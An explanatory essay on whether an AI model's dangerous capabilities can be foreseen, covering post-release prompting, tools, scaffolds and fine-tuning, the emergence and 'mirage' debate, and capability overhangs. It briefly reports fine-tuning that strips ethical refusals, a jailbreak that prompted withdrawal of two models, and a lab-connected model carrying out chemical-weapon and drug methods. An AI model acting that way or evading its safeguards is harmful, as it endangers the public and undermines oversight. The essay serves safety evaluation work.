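# Capability gains from scaffolding, prompting and fine-tuning after an AI model's release

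## What can still change in a model after it is trained

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. The main training run costs tens of millions of dollars or more and ends on a definite date, but what people can do with the model keeps growing afterwards. Users find better ways to phrase requests, programmers connect the model to search engines and other software, and companies train it a little further on their own material. An enhancement is any technique that raises a model's performance after the main training run. A post-release enhancement is one that is first applied after the model is available to users.

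These gains matter for safety because developers and governments judge how dangerous a model is largely by testing it before release. If the model can later do much more than it did in the test, their judgement was based on an underestimate of its abilities. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the risk that a developer releases a model widely without trying hard to bring out its abilities, and a technique discovered afterwards shows that the safeguards were too weak. This differs from an older argument that dangerous abilities are unforeseeable because they appear suddenly as models grow, which concerns abilities that arise in training rather than those discovered after release.

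### From pretraining to use

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, went through the same stages as most such models, starting with pretraining. In this stage, the network repeatedly predicts the next piece of text (a token) and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of about $50 million for the computing alone, which few organisations can pay. Once pretraining ends, the network's size and design are fixed, and its weights contain nothing about events after the training text was collected.

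In post-training, which follows pretraining, the developer trains the network again on much smaller sets of material, such as examples of instructions carried out well, human ratings of answers, and problems with checkable solutions. This turns a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and refuses some of them. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, compares this stage to a Formula 1 season, in which a team arrives with a new chassis and engine, then spends the year improving the aerodynamics and can gain more from that than from the next chassis. Lambert's team raised the average score of OLMoE, a small open model, on post-training tests from 35 to 48 while leaving most of the pretraining unchanged.

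When OpenAI released GPT-4, it kept the model on its own computers. Users sent text and received text back, and the company could alter or withdraw the model at any time. The developer of an open-weight model instead lets anyone download the weights. After that, nobody can recall the copies, and anyone who has a copy can change it.

Outsiders who use a hosted model control the prompt, the tools, the software that calls it and, within limits, how much computation they pay for. The developer also keeps improving the model after release. In his June 2024 essay *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner reports that GPT-4's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, had risen from about 50% to 72% since its release. He credits better post-training, citing John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. The name "GPT-4" therefore covered several sets of weights, and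 some of the gains after release came from the company that built the model. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counts two sources of later gains: the developer's own improvements before its next round of tests, and the work of malicious or reckless outsiders, particularly if they steal the weights.

### How the enhancements work

England had 23 weekdays in May 2023, but two regular bank holidays and an extra one for the coronation of Charles III left 20 working days. Suppose a user asks a model how many working days there were that month, and the model's training text ends in 2021, so it contains nothing about the coronation holiday. If the user demands a bare number, the model has to produce it at once and might well reply 22.

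A step-by-step prompt (researchers call the technique "chain of thought") gets the model to write out its working. The model predicts each token from the text so far, including what it has just written, so it can use a partial result in the next step. It now lists the weeks, counts 23 weekdays and subtracts the two holidays it has learned about to get 21, which is still the wrong answer even though the arithmetic is correct.

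Worked examples in the prompt help when the model has misread the task, for instance by counting bank holidays as working days, but they add no information about May 2023. The user puts solved examples for three other months before the question, and the model continues the pattern.

Tools can extend what a model can do after it is trained. The model writes a request in an agreed format, an ordinary program carries it out, and the result is added to the text the model reads next. For example, a web search can return the government's list of bank holidays, which the model can then use in its answer. In 2023, tool use often required extra training. Davidson and colleagues describe Toolformer, a model that its makers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system. Developers now commonly teach models to call tools before release,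 so an outsider only has to describe a new tool in the prompt.

A scaffold is the software that runs such steps in a loop. It gives the model the task and a record of everything done so far, executes the model's next action, adds the result to the record and prompts the model again. For the working-days question, the model might write a short script, run it, read an error message, correct the script, compare the output with the official list and stop. This process is elaborate for a single month, but it becomes useful if the question covers every month since 1990 in each nation of the United Kingdom, because the work no longer fits in one reply. Scaffolds can also keep notes, hand parts of a job to copies of the model, or set one copy to criticise another.

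Sampling many answers relies on a model picking its words partly at random. The user asks the same question forty times and takes the most common answer, or has a second model, a verifier, score the answers. This filters out occasional counting mistakes but not an error that most of the answers share, so without the search tool the most common answer would probably be 21.

A larger token budget lets the model work longer on a single attempt, so it can recount, try another method or correct a mistake. Aschenbrenner roughly equates hundreds of tokens with a few minutes of human thought, hundreds of thousands with a working week, and millions with several months. In 2024 he judged that models could use only hundreds of tokens coherently. Extra tokens soon stop helping with the May 2023 question, but they might keep helping with a large programming project.

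Fine-tuning is further training on a small, chosen set of data, and it changes the model's weights. A few hundred solved calendar questions could make the model count in steps without a reminder, and a few documents about the coronation could teach it the missing holiday. Fine-tuning can also remove behaviour that the developer put in on purpose. In its guidelines for testers, METR (2024) expects small amounts of fine-tuning to remove a model's ethical refusals.

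The costs below come from examples that Davidson and colleagues collected in 2023, except for the token budget.

| Enhancement | Does it need the weights? | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt | No | No training; about 10 times the computation per answer |
| Worked examples | No | No training; 5 to 50 times the computation per answer |
| Tools | Only if the model has not yet learned to call them | Toolformer: fine-tuning at about 0.1% of the original training compute |
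| Scaffold | No | One coding agent: no training; about 80 times the computation per answer |
| Many answers, one chosen | No, though a verifier needs training of its own | 100 candidates and a verifier: about 0.05% of training compute; 200 times the computation per answer |
| Larger token budget | No, if the service lets users set it | Rises with the number of tokens |
| Fine-tuning on chosen data | Yes, or a service that the developer runs | From about 0.04% to 10% of training compute |

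Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it as they please, whether they downloaded the weights, stole them or work at the laboratory that holds them. Outsiders can sometimes fine-tune a model whose weights are unpublished, as the makers of *AI Dungeon*, a text adventure game, did with OpenAI's GPT-3. Securing the weights limits who can fine-tune a model, but METR warns that it is still hard to set an upper limit on what clever prompts and tools might achieve, especially once many users are trying different things. Those users differ widely in skill and money. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists differences among malicious actors in their technical ability to apply these techniques, their subject expertise and their computing power.

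### Three kinds of surprise

People use the term "unexpected capabilities" for several very different situations. In one, a trained model has an ability that nobody predicted before training. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) gives the example of three-digit addition, which small versions of GPT-3 almost always got wrong and the largest version mostly got right. Such an ability may surprise the developer, but ordinary testing before release will find it if the tests cover it.

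A language model accepts any text as input, so it can be released with abilities that no one has looked for. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of *AI Dungeon*, whose makers had set GPT-3 up for fantasy role-play. Players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any subject. More testing, by more people with more unusual ideas, reduces such surprises but cannot rule them out.

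Other abilities appear only when someone adds a later enhancement. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) mentions a group that gave a language model internet access, the ability to run code, hardware manuals and remote control of an automated laboratory. The group reported that the system was in some cases willing to outline and carry out viable methods for making illegal drugs and chemical weapons. A tester using only a chat window might have seen the outline but could not have seen the execution, which depended on the equipment.

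It is hard to tell an untested ability from one that depends on a later technique, since a better prompt often brings out something that was in the weights all along. METR's guidelines for testers class a failure as "spurious" if a small fix would remove it on all tasks, as when an agent submits its answer unchecked with most of its token budget unused. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept or loses track of information from earlier in the task. A middle class covers fixes that help on one kind of task and hurt on another. METR tells testers to repair spurious failures or count them as successes, and to let real ones stand after an honest attempt to improve them. By this rule, testers could have found a later gain on release day if it comes only from removing spurious failures. They are harder to blame for missing a gain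 that overcomes real failures. METR described its categories as informed guesses that it had not yet confirmed by experiment.

Discussions of regulation often treat failing to predict a capability and failing to detect it in testing as one problem, though evidence of one failure is weak evidence of the other. Anderljung and colleagues, for example, claim in a chapter heading that dangerous capabilities can arise "unpredictably and undetected".

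### Unforeseeable for whom, and when

Whether a gain is foreseeable depends on who is forecasting, when, and with what information. The developer of a hosted model has the weights, unpublished techniques and experience with earlier models. An outside tester may have a few weeks of access, and an official may have only the tester's report. Even the developer is badly placed to foresee gains in an open-weight model. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that a company cannot imitate in its own tests everything that the whole research community might later invent. It can still forecast improvements and watch for them.

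A model's release date matters just as much, because it affects which later gains people could foresee. Step-by-step prompting was discovered after GPT-3's release in 2020 and came into wide use in 2022. By the time GPT-4 came out in 2023, anyone in the field could foresee that people would use the technique with it.

A test score means little to a forecaster who does not know how the tester got it. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and argue that a claim about a model's capabilities that omits the set-up is only a claim about one testing configuration. Among the full-text papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclosed whether it was switched on. A forecaster who relies on published papers will be surprised by gains that the original testers could have predicted from their own notes.

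The gains that testers find also depend on how much effort they put in. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends that testers put about as much effort into enhancing a model as a motivated bad actor would, but notes that there is no clear place to stop because further improvement is always possible. A developer could have foreseen a gain that another month of work would have revealed, but whether it should have done that work is a separate question.

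A forecaster may not know which technique will work or how large the gain will be, and it helps to keep these two questions separate. In *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, Eli and Joel set out to estimate the size of the gain, expressed as the multiple of training compute that would have had the same effect. Such a forecast need not name the technique. Ganguli and colleagues make a similar point about scale when they observe that daily weather is less predictable than seasonal averages. But safety can depend on a single dangerous task, and a forecast that is quite accurate on average across many tasks can still be little help in predicting the gain on that one. Davidson and colleagues note that enhancements often help in only one domain. Conversely, everyone may expect better scaffolds but have little idea how much they will add. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues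 still considered it unknown how much several enhancements could add in combination.

### Overhangs, gaps and "unhobbling"

The word "overhang" has changed meaning, which can cause confusion. Jones, in *Are We in an AI Overhang?*, a post from July 2020, used it for a situation in which people could already build far more powerful AI but had not realised it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, applied the idea to models that already existed. In *Import AI 310*, Clark (2022) wrote of a "capability overhang" after reading a list of 137 abilities that had emerged in larger models, and asked what else the models could do that nobody had thought to test. This may be the first use of the phrase in that sense. Willison (March 2023) quoted Clark as saying that when GPT-4 was released, neither OpenAI nor its partners had "a clue as to the true extent" of what it could do.

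The phrase "capability overhang" has since acquired another meaning. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (January 2026) defined it as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. Three days later, Osborne's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) used it for the lead that heavy users have over everyone else. Neither usage implies that a model has abilities its developer failed to measure.

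Anderljung and colleagues (2023) listed "post-deployment enhancement" as one reason a model's assessed risk may change after release. The same year, Davidson and colleagues used a broader term, "post-training enhancements", for techniques applied after pretraining, including those applied after deployment. Aschenbrenner's "unhobbling" (2024) is broader still, covering scaffolds and tools, the human-feedback training that a developer completes before release, and the longer texts that newer models can read. Figures for unhobbling therefore do not measure post-release gains alone.

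"Elicitation" means trying to get a model's best performance on a task. The "elicitation gap" is the difference between the score that testers measured and the score that better elicitation would have produced. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* advised testers in 2024 on how to allow for "elicitation gaps". That year Apollo Research, which also tests models, wrote of an "evals gap", which Gringras and Salahshoor treat as the same problem. Some writers call a large elicitation gap in models already in use an "elicitation overhang". A participant in the online discussion of *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* used both terms in 2025, guessing that the overhang had shrunk or held steady since GPT-4.

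## The view that scale makes dangerous capabilities unforeseeable

The older argument that dangerous capabilities are unforeseeable is about pretraining. A developer planning a larger model can forecast quite accurately how well it will predict text, but has much more trouble forecasting what it will be able to do. If one of its new abilities is dangerous, the developer may learn of it only after training the model.

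### Smooth loss and uneven abilities

During pretraining, developers track a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. The loss is high when the model gave little probability to the token that actually came next. It falls as developers add computation, training text and parameters (the individual weights of the network), so regularly that researchers call the relationship a scaling law. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that such curves span more than seven orders of magnitude.

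Scores on particular tasks are often much less regular. Ganguli and colleagues report that every version of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit addition problems right, while the version with 13 billion got 8% and the version with 175 billion got 80%. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing earns 25%. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters all scored under 30% on it, while the version with 280 billion scored 60%. Ganguli and colleagues explain that any one task is a tiny part of all the text a model can produce, so performance on it can change quickly while the average over all that text changes slowly.

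Wei and colleagues, most of them then at Google, define an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. On a graph of score against training compute, the score stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above chance, so nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the flat part of the curve. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 reached its threshold at about 2 × 10²² operations of training compute, and LaMDA, a Google model, needed about five times as much.

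The most telling example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one worked example, GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at its full size. DeepMind's Chinchilla, trained with about 5 × 10²³ operations, also failed. GPT-3's developers suspected, plausibly, that the cause was the network's design, which reads text in one direction only. They proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both. Google then trained PaLM, which has the same one-directional design, with 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. PaLM beat chance, which showed that more scale was enough without a change in design.

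The size at which an ability appears also differs between families of models. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, even though the larger LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not. They suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons. A developer therefore cannot treat the size at which one family acquired an ability as a safe limit for the next. Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities also includes techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting, that help only models above a certain size.

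### From surprising abilities to dangerous ones

Ganguli and colleagues call their examples relatively harmless, but argue that harmful abilities could appear in the same way and "may be difficult to anticipate". Suppose a developer's current model fails every test of finding and exploiting serious flaws in software. Extending the flat line suggests that the next model, with ten times the compute, will fail too. If this ability behaves like three-digit addition, the developer will have planned its security and release around a wrong forecast. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the same example and adds that a sudden jump leaves less time for precautions than a gradual rise.

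Applying findings about arithmetic to hacking is an argument by analogy. The tasks in Wei and colleagues' main list include sums, exam questions and detecting toxic comments, and none tests ability with weapons or cyberattacks. In a separate discussion of "emergent risks", they name inadvertent deception and producing harmful content as behaviours that might appear only in future models. The analogy is still reasonable, because models learn harmful skills in the same way as harmless ones. It supports the claim that a dangerous ability could appear without warning, but it does not show how likely that is.

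Ganguli and colleagues tested one ability they consider harmful in itself. They gave models of increasing size descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each would reoffend. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, an algorithm built to score such risks. When the description included race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. But the ratio rose smoothly with size from about 12 billion parameters, so this is better evidence that models acquire harmful abilities nobody has looked for than that they acquire them suddenly.

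### The mirage objection

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps in capability come from how researchers mark the answers. Suppose a model must give a five-digit answer and gets each digit right independently with probability p. If researchers give credit only for a fully correct answer, the model succeeds with probability p⁵.

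| Chance of getting one digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.03% |
| 40% | 3 | 1% |
| 60% | 2 | 8% |
| 80% | 1 | 33% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

If each row stands for a larger model than the one above, the number of wrong digits falls steadily, by one per row, but the share of perfect answers hardly changes over the first two steps and then rises sharply. A small test set exaggerates the effect. The model in the top row would get about one question in 3,000 right, so it would almost certainly score zero on a test of 100 questions and seem to lack the ability.

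Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to the scaling laws. They assume that the loss per token follows a power law, (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a constant and α is negative. The probability of getting one token right is then exp(−(N/c)^α). If errors are independent, the probability of getting L tokens right is that probability raised to the power L. They acknowledge that errors are not independent, since a model that gets one digit wrong is more likely to get others wrong, but the resulting curves resemble the published ones.

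They then tested the idea on GPT-3 models of four sizes, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When the researchers marked each answer right or wrong, the models seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. When they instead counted how many tokens needed correcting in the same answers, the improvement was gradual. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on the right-or-wrong measure. The researchers also produced "emergence" in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of it, by counting an image as correctly reconstructed only if the error fell below a cutoff.

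BIG-Bench uses 39 preferred metrics, of which at most 5 showed signs of emergence on an automatic measure and 4 did so in a list that Jason Wei compiled by hand. Two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the cases on that list: exact match, which requires the output to be perfect, and multiple-choice grade, which gives credit only if the model rates the right option most likely. The counts of 5 and 4 are of metrics, so they do not show what share of tasks improve smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that with more than 220 tasks, dozens of metrics and about ten model families, some curves will appear to jump by chance.

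The paper soon reached Congress. According to CSET, the Science Committee of the US House of Representatives wrote that Wei and colleagues' work had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". Schaeffer had said in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". The paper is more cautious than either statement. It concludes that some earlier reports of emergence seem to be artefacts, and states that it does not claim language models cannot have emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues had warned in 2022 that exact-match scoring could make gradual improvement look like a jump.

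### What a smooth metric leaves open

Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people often care about all-or-nothing success. For someone who asks for 15 + 23, an answer of 37 is close to 38 but of little use. Many dangerous tasks likewise require every step to work, so an attack on a computer network that gets nine of its ten steps right may achieve nothing. The reply shows that jumps matter in practice, but not that they are unforeseeable. A researcher who can measure each step's success rate and its trend can use the formula above to forecast the jump.

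Researchers often do not know what the steps in a task are. Barak's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply once that height approaches a metre. A coach who measures jump height can therefore predict success. Barak argues that for many real tasks, nobody knows the equivalent of jump height before a model has solved the task, so even a precise forecast of loss may not reveal what the next model can do.

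Researchers also found the smooth metrics after they had seen the jumps. CSET says it is unresolved whether such metrics can predict performance at model sizes nobody has yet trained. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the mirage paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will jump, or when. Wei and colleagues had already found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, small models' loss on the correct answers improved while their scores stayed near chance. This was evidence of hidden progress, but it did not let them calculate the scale at which scores would rise sharply.

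The problem is harder still for most dangerous tasks, because nobody has a smooth metric for them even in hindsight. CSET describes an experiment by the Rand Corporation, a research organisation, in which groups with and without a language model spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans for biological attacks. The models of the time did not seem to help. Counting the wrong digits in a sum is much easier than finding a measure that rises steadily as models improve and shows the size at which they would start to make such plans significantly better.

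Some jumps also remain after a change of metric. Wei points to a task of transliterating from the phonetic alphabet, on which even the loss has a large kink. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a theoretical example, a retrieval problem that a network cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. Changing the metric does not enable a network with too few layers to solve it. But anyone who knows the minimum can predict this kind of jump, so an ability can appear abruptly and still be foreseeable.

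### Forecasting task scores since the mirage paper

A smooth curve can also be hard to predict. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, and traced how the probability a model gives to the right answer becomes a benchmark score. On a set of school science questions, the logarithm of that probability correlated strongly (above 0.75) with training compute for about 90% of the questions. When they compared the right answer only with the other options, the share fell to about 40%.

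The wrong options cause this drop. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 20%, but also raises the probability of one wrong option from 8% to 25%. The larger model now gets the question wrong, so a forecaster has to predict how both probabilities will change. The Brier score, a continuous measure that had made LaMDA's jumps disappear in the 2023 paper, did not restore the lost predictability. This weakens the optimistic reading of the mirage result, and some of the same researchers helped produce the evidence.

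CSET reports that in competitions run by Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, human forecasters in 2021 badly underestimated what language models would score on certain tests in 2022. Forecasts made in 2022 for the following year were much more accurate.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, were too noisy to read, showed no trend or jumped suddenly. Predictable scaling was therefore the exception in a set of ordinary, widely used tests, but the study does not show that 61% of abilities are emergent, because only the sudden jumps resemble emergence in Wei's sense. The trend could also depend on details of the set-up. On CommonsenseQA,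 a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean line in another's. Lourie and colleagues expect that better techniques may overcome some of these difficulties.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that accuracy often follows simple power laws under controlled conditions, but notes that these laws frequently fail under realistic conditions. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues write that well-chosen metrics reduce this irregularity but do not remove it. They also cite a finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities. On this account, the link between loss and ability is quite regular, but forecasters do not know which abilities will appear at a loss no model has yet reached.

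In November 2026, a Stanford team published a method aimed at the hardest case, in which all the small models score close to zero. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make the test easier by degrees. They show the model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of tokens, until even small models get some answers right. Scores then rise smoothly with the amount of help. Leaving aside a floor and a ceiling, their law is

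accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃),

where C is the logarithm of training compute (or of the number of parameters), H is the amount of help, the βs are fitted constants and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. More help thus has the same effect as more compute, at a fixed rate of exchange. The researchers fit the law to small models with various amounts of help, then set H to zero and read off the score of a large model working alone.

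They tried this on Delphi, a series of models that differ mainly in scale, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Delphi's scores stay very low until training compute reaches about 10²² operations and then rise, the pattern Wei and colleagues call emergent. Using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, the team forecast the score of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute to within 3 percentage points of its actual 25.9%. A standard scaling law's forecast was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, their method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

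This is strong evidence against the claim that nobody can foresee a jump from below its threshold, but weaker evidence about dangerous abilities. The team tested its forecasts on large models that already existed and on problems with verified solutions. Only one of its five model families, Delphi, was designed for this kind of study, and even there the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2 when the team used only the original training runs, which mostly included one run per model size. The team did not try the method on safety tests, but it suggests that a hint could replay part of a successful attempt and leave the model to finish. That could work for a cyberattack that experts have already carried out in a test environment. It would be harder for a task that nobody has completed or whose solution nobody can safely write down.

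As of late 2026, the claim that emergent abilities are unpredictable in principle is no longer plausible. In practice, however, before training a much larger model, developers still have no proven way to forecast most of the dangerous capabilities it might have.

### Models that already exist

Even this practical claim is about models that nobody has trained yet. GPT-3's results did not indicate that PaLM would beat chance on Word in Context, but once Google had trained PaLM, anyone with access could find out by running the test. A dangerous ability can likewise be measured before release, however abruptly it appeared between one model and the next, and the developer can still add safeguards or withhold the model. The argument from scale is therefore a reason to expect surprises from a deployed model only if testing at release missed the ability.

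Testers could be more likely to miss an ability that appears abruptly with scale, because they have limited time and may not look for something that every smaller model lacked. Building a good test can also take longer than the release schedule allows. CSET notes that almost a year passed after GPT-4's release before researchers had developed and run trials of its usefulness for planning biological attacks.

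But these are weaknesses of testing, and they would remain even if every ability improved smoothly with scale. The bias in predicting reoffending grew gradually, and a developer that never thought to ask about defendants would still have missed it. Similarly, a perfect forecast of a new model's scores would cover only the prompts and tools the forecaster had considered. Some writers therefore see enhancement after release as a better reason to expect surprises from models already in use.

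## The view that later enhancement is the stronger ground

Testers can only try a model with the prompts, tools and scaffolds that exist at the time. If later ones can make the model much more capable, there is reason to expect surprises after release, whether or not abilities appear suddenly as models grow.

### The argument step by step

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Released models have abilities that their testers did not bring out.
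2. Cheap techniques that people find later bring some of these abilities out.
3. Many people are in a position to look for such techniques.
4. Nobody can list the techniques in advance.
5. So a test at release does not settle what the model can do.

The first three premises are empirical. The fourth is partly a matter of logic, since anyone who could fully describe an undiscovered technique would already have discovered it. But how much the unlisted techniques will add is also an empirical question.

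Anderljung and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model could excel at so many tasks that testing them all is nearly impossible. They quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a developer has to deploy a model to a million people before discovering some of what it can do. They also mention a user who found, years after GPT-3's release, that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. The case shows that odd behaviour can go unnoticed for a long time, although a malfunction is not an ability. Repeated tests of the same model are better evidence. Gringras and Salahshoor cite Apollo Research's observation that models which fail without tools or a scaffold often succeed with better elicitation. They also cite METR's finding that, on certain multi-step tasks, changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version.

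Step-by-step prompting is the standard example of a cheap technique discovered after a model's release. CSET notes that it can make models much better at mathematics without further training, and that tests which ignore such techniques will probably understate what models can do. Davidson and colleagues point out that because these techniques cost little, they are available to people who could never afford to train a leading model.

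Anderljung and colleagues list five techniques, including automated prompt engineering, in which a language model writes new prompts and searches among them for those that work best. They also point out that most of the tools models used in 2023 were designed for people. If companies start designing tools for models, the combination of model and tool will improve even if the model itself doesn't change.

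CSET adds that tests can generally show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. If a tester fails to find a prompt that gets past a model's refusals, an automated search might still find one. This would be true even if nobody ever improved the model. The empirical premises make this possibility a practical concern because they give reasons to think that undiscovered techniques exist and that someone will find them.

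One could object to the phrase "bring out" because it suggests that the ability was in the model all along. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, argue that the capability to attack computer systems belongs to the model, the scaffold and the method of testing together. On this view, the testers tested one system and other people later built a different one around the same model, so the testers did not overlook anything inside the model. The conclusion still follows and is easier to defend, because nobody has to show that the ability was hidden in the weights.

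However, the conclusion is weaker than the claim that a deployed model's dangerous capabilities are unforeseeable. Someone could accept all four premises and still set a reliable upper limit on how much the unknown techniques will add. Defending the stronger claim would require showing that nobody can set such a limit for the dangerous tasks.

### An overhang that nobody has measured

In a September 2025 online post about AI overhangs, Gabriel Alfour argued from later enhancement, without relying on jumps with scale. Alfour, who had studied open-source models at the AI company Conjecture, wrote that when OpenAI released GPT-3, nobody knew about most of the capabilities it is now known to have. People found them by playing with the model, building better scaffolds, improving their prompts and examining the network's internals. Alfour expects the newest models to have many untapped abilities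 too, because companies are racing to train the next model instead of studying the ones they have. A company that got as much as it could out of each model before training another would leave a much smaller overhang.

Alfour sees the danger in how people use the tests. Many safety plans set a red line, a level of ability at which a developer must stop or add safeguards. A model that can already do much more than the tests reveal may have crossed that line long before any test detects it. Alfour also thinks people underestimate overhangs because they tend to assume that what they do not know about does not exist.

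The post contains no measurements, and GPT-3 may be a poor guide to later models. In 2020, people had little experience prompting a model of that size, so they had much to discover. Someone testing a model in 2025 could start from five years of published techniques. Several commenters doubted that the overhang was large or still growing.

Alfour's claim that safety frameworks take no account of the overhang is too strong. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers' policies partly on how they allow for enhancements. One developer, which scored only 25% on this point, says that when it prepares a model for testing, it tries to account for the tools and scaffolds an attacker might use "in the current ecosystem". It also considers that AI systems doing AI research might make further enhancements more likely. The reviewers praised this but wanted more detail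 on how the developer allows for it. However, testing a model with current tools cannot show how much later tools will add to its capabilities.

Anderljung and colleagues had already proposed that developers regularly repeat a light version of the risk assessment, for example every three months, to account for enhancements that did not exist at the time of the original. If the original assessment leaves real doubt about what later techniques might do, the developer would keep the weights away from high-risk parties and monitor the model closely. After a period such as 12 months without clear evidence of severe risk, the model could count as safe in this respect.

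GPT-3's history suggests that a year of monitoring after release can be too short. A year that began with the model's release in 2020 would have ended in 2021, before step-by-step prompting came into wide use. That technique did not make GPT-3 dangerous, but one that caught on equally late could make a more capable model dangerous.

Measuring an overhang directly is also awkward because the research would make AI more capable. Researchers would have to find the techniques that bring out the untapped abilities, and Alfour expects many techniques that work on weaker models to work on newer ones too. Without this research, Alfour warns, people may only begin to notice the overhang after a pause in AI development.

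### Compared with the argument from scale

The metric objection is much weaker against the argument from enhancement, because that argument compares a model with itself on the same questions. In the earlier example of a five-digit answer, suppose that a better prompt, instead of a larger model, raises the accuracy per digit from 60% to 80%. The number of perfect answers rises fourfold, while the average number of wrong digits per answer falls from two to one. The choice of metric affects how large and sudden the gain looks, but the model improves on both metrics.

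The metric objection therefore applies as much to claims of "jumps" after release as to claims of jumps with scale, but the argument from enhancement does not depend on jumps. Scoring partial credit could even make some later gains easier to foresee. A model that gets most steps of a dangerous task right but never completes it may need only a modest enhancement to succeed, and a tester who records only complete successes will not see how close it is.

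The argument from enhancement also applies directly to models already in use, whereas the argument from scale applies to them only if testers missed something. But the argument from enhancement holds only while somebody keeps working on the model. Alfour observes that researchers put much more effort into improving the newest models than into studying old ones such as GPT-3 or Llama-2. An old model may keep untapped abilities for years because few people are looking for them.

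Only an organisation that can pay for a large training run can produce unexpected capabilities through scale, and it knows when the run will end, so it can plan its tests in advance. Far more people can produce them by enhancing an existing model, and they need not tell anyone beforehand. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA, a language model from Meta, trying to recreate ChatGPT. However, people who find a good technique often publish it. Anderljung and colleagues advise developers to follow these publications and to monitor what customers build with their models. This can give early warning of techniques that people share, but not of those an attacker keeps secret.

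The ability to withdraw a dangerous model depends mainly on who has the weights. A developer can withhold a model before release, or switch it off afterwards if the model is hosted. In June 2026, a US export-control directive suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by disabling both for all customers. As Riegler and colleagues recount, Anthropic understood the cause to be a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) that essentially asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The government lifted the directive on 30 June, after its researchers had tested the safeguards. The episode shows that withdrawal can work, but it doesn't show that the jailbreak revealed a new capability. Anthropic said that the flaws looked relatively simple and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

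Nobody could recall LLaMA once its weights had spread. Meta gave them only to researchers who applied, but within a week of the announcement users had posted them on several websites. The Stanford team later took its own model offline over concerns about cost and safety, but left the code and instructions for rebuilding it publicly available. A published technique is just as hard to recall, and it may work on many models. This makes failing to foresee a dangerous ability more harmful, though it doesn't make the ability harder to foresee.

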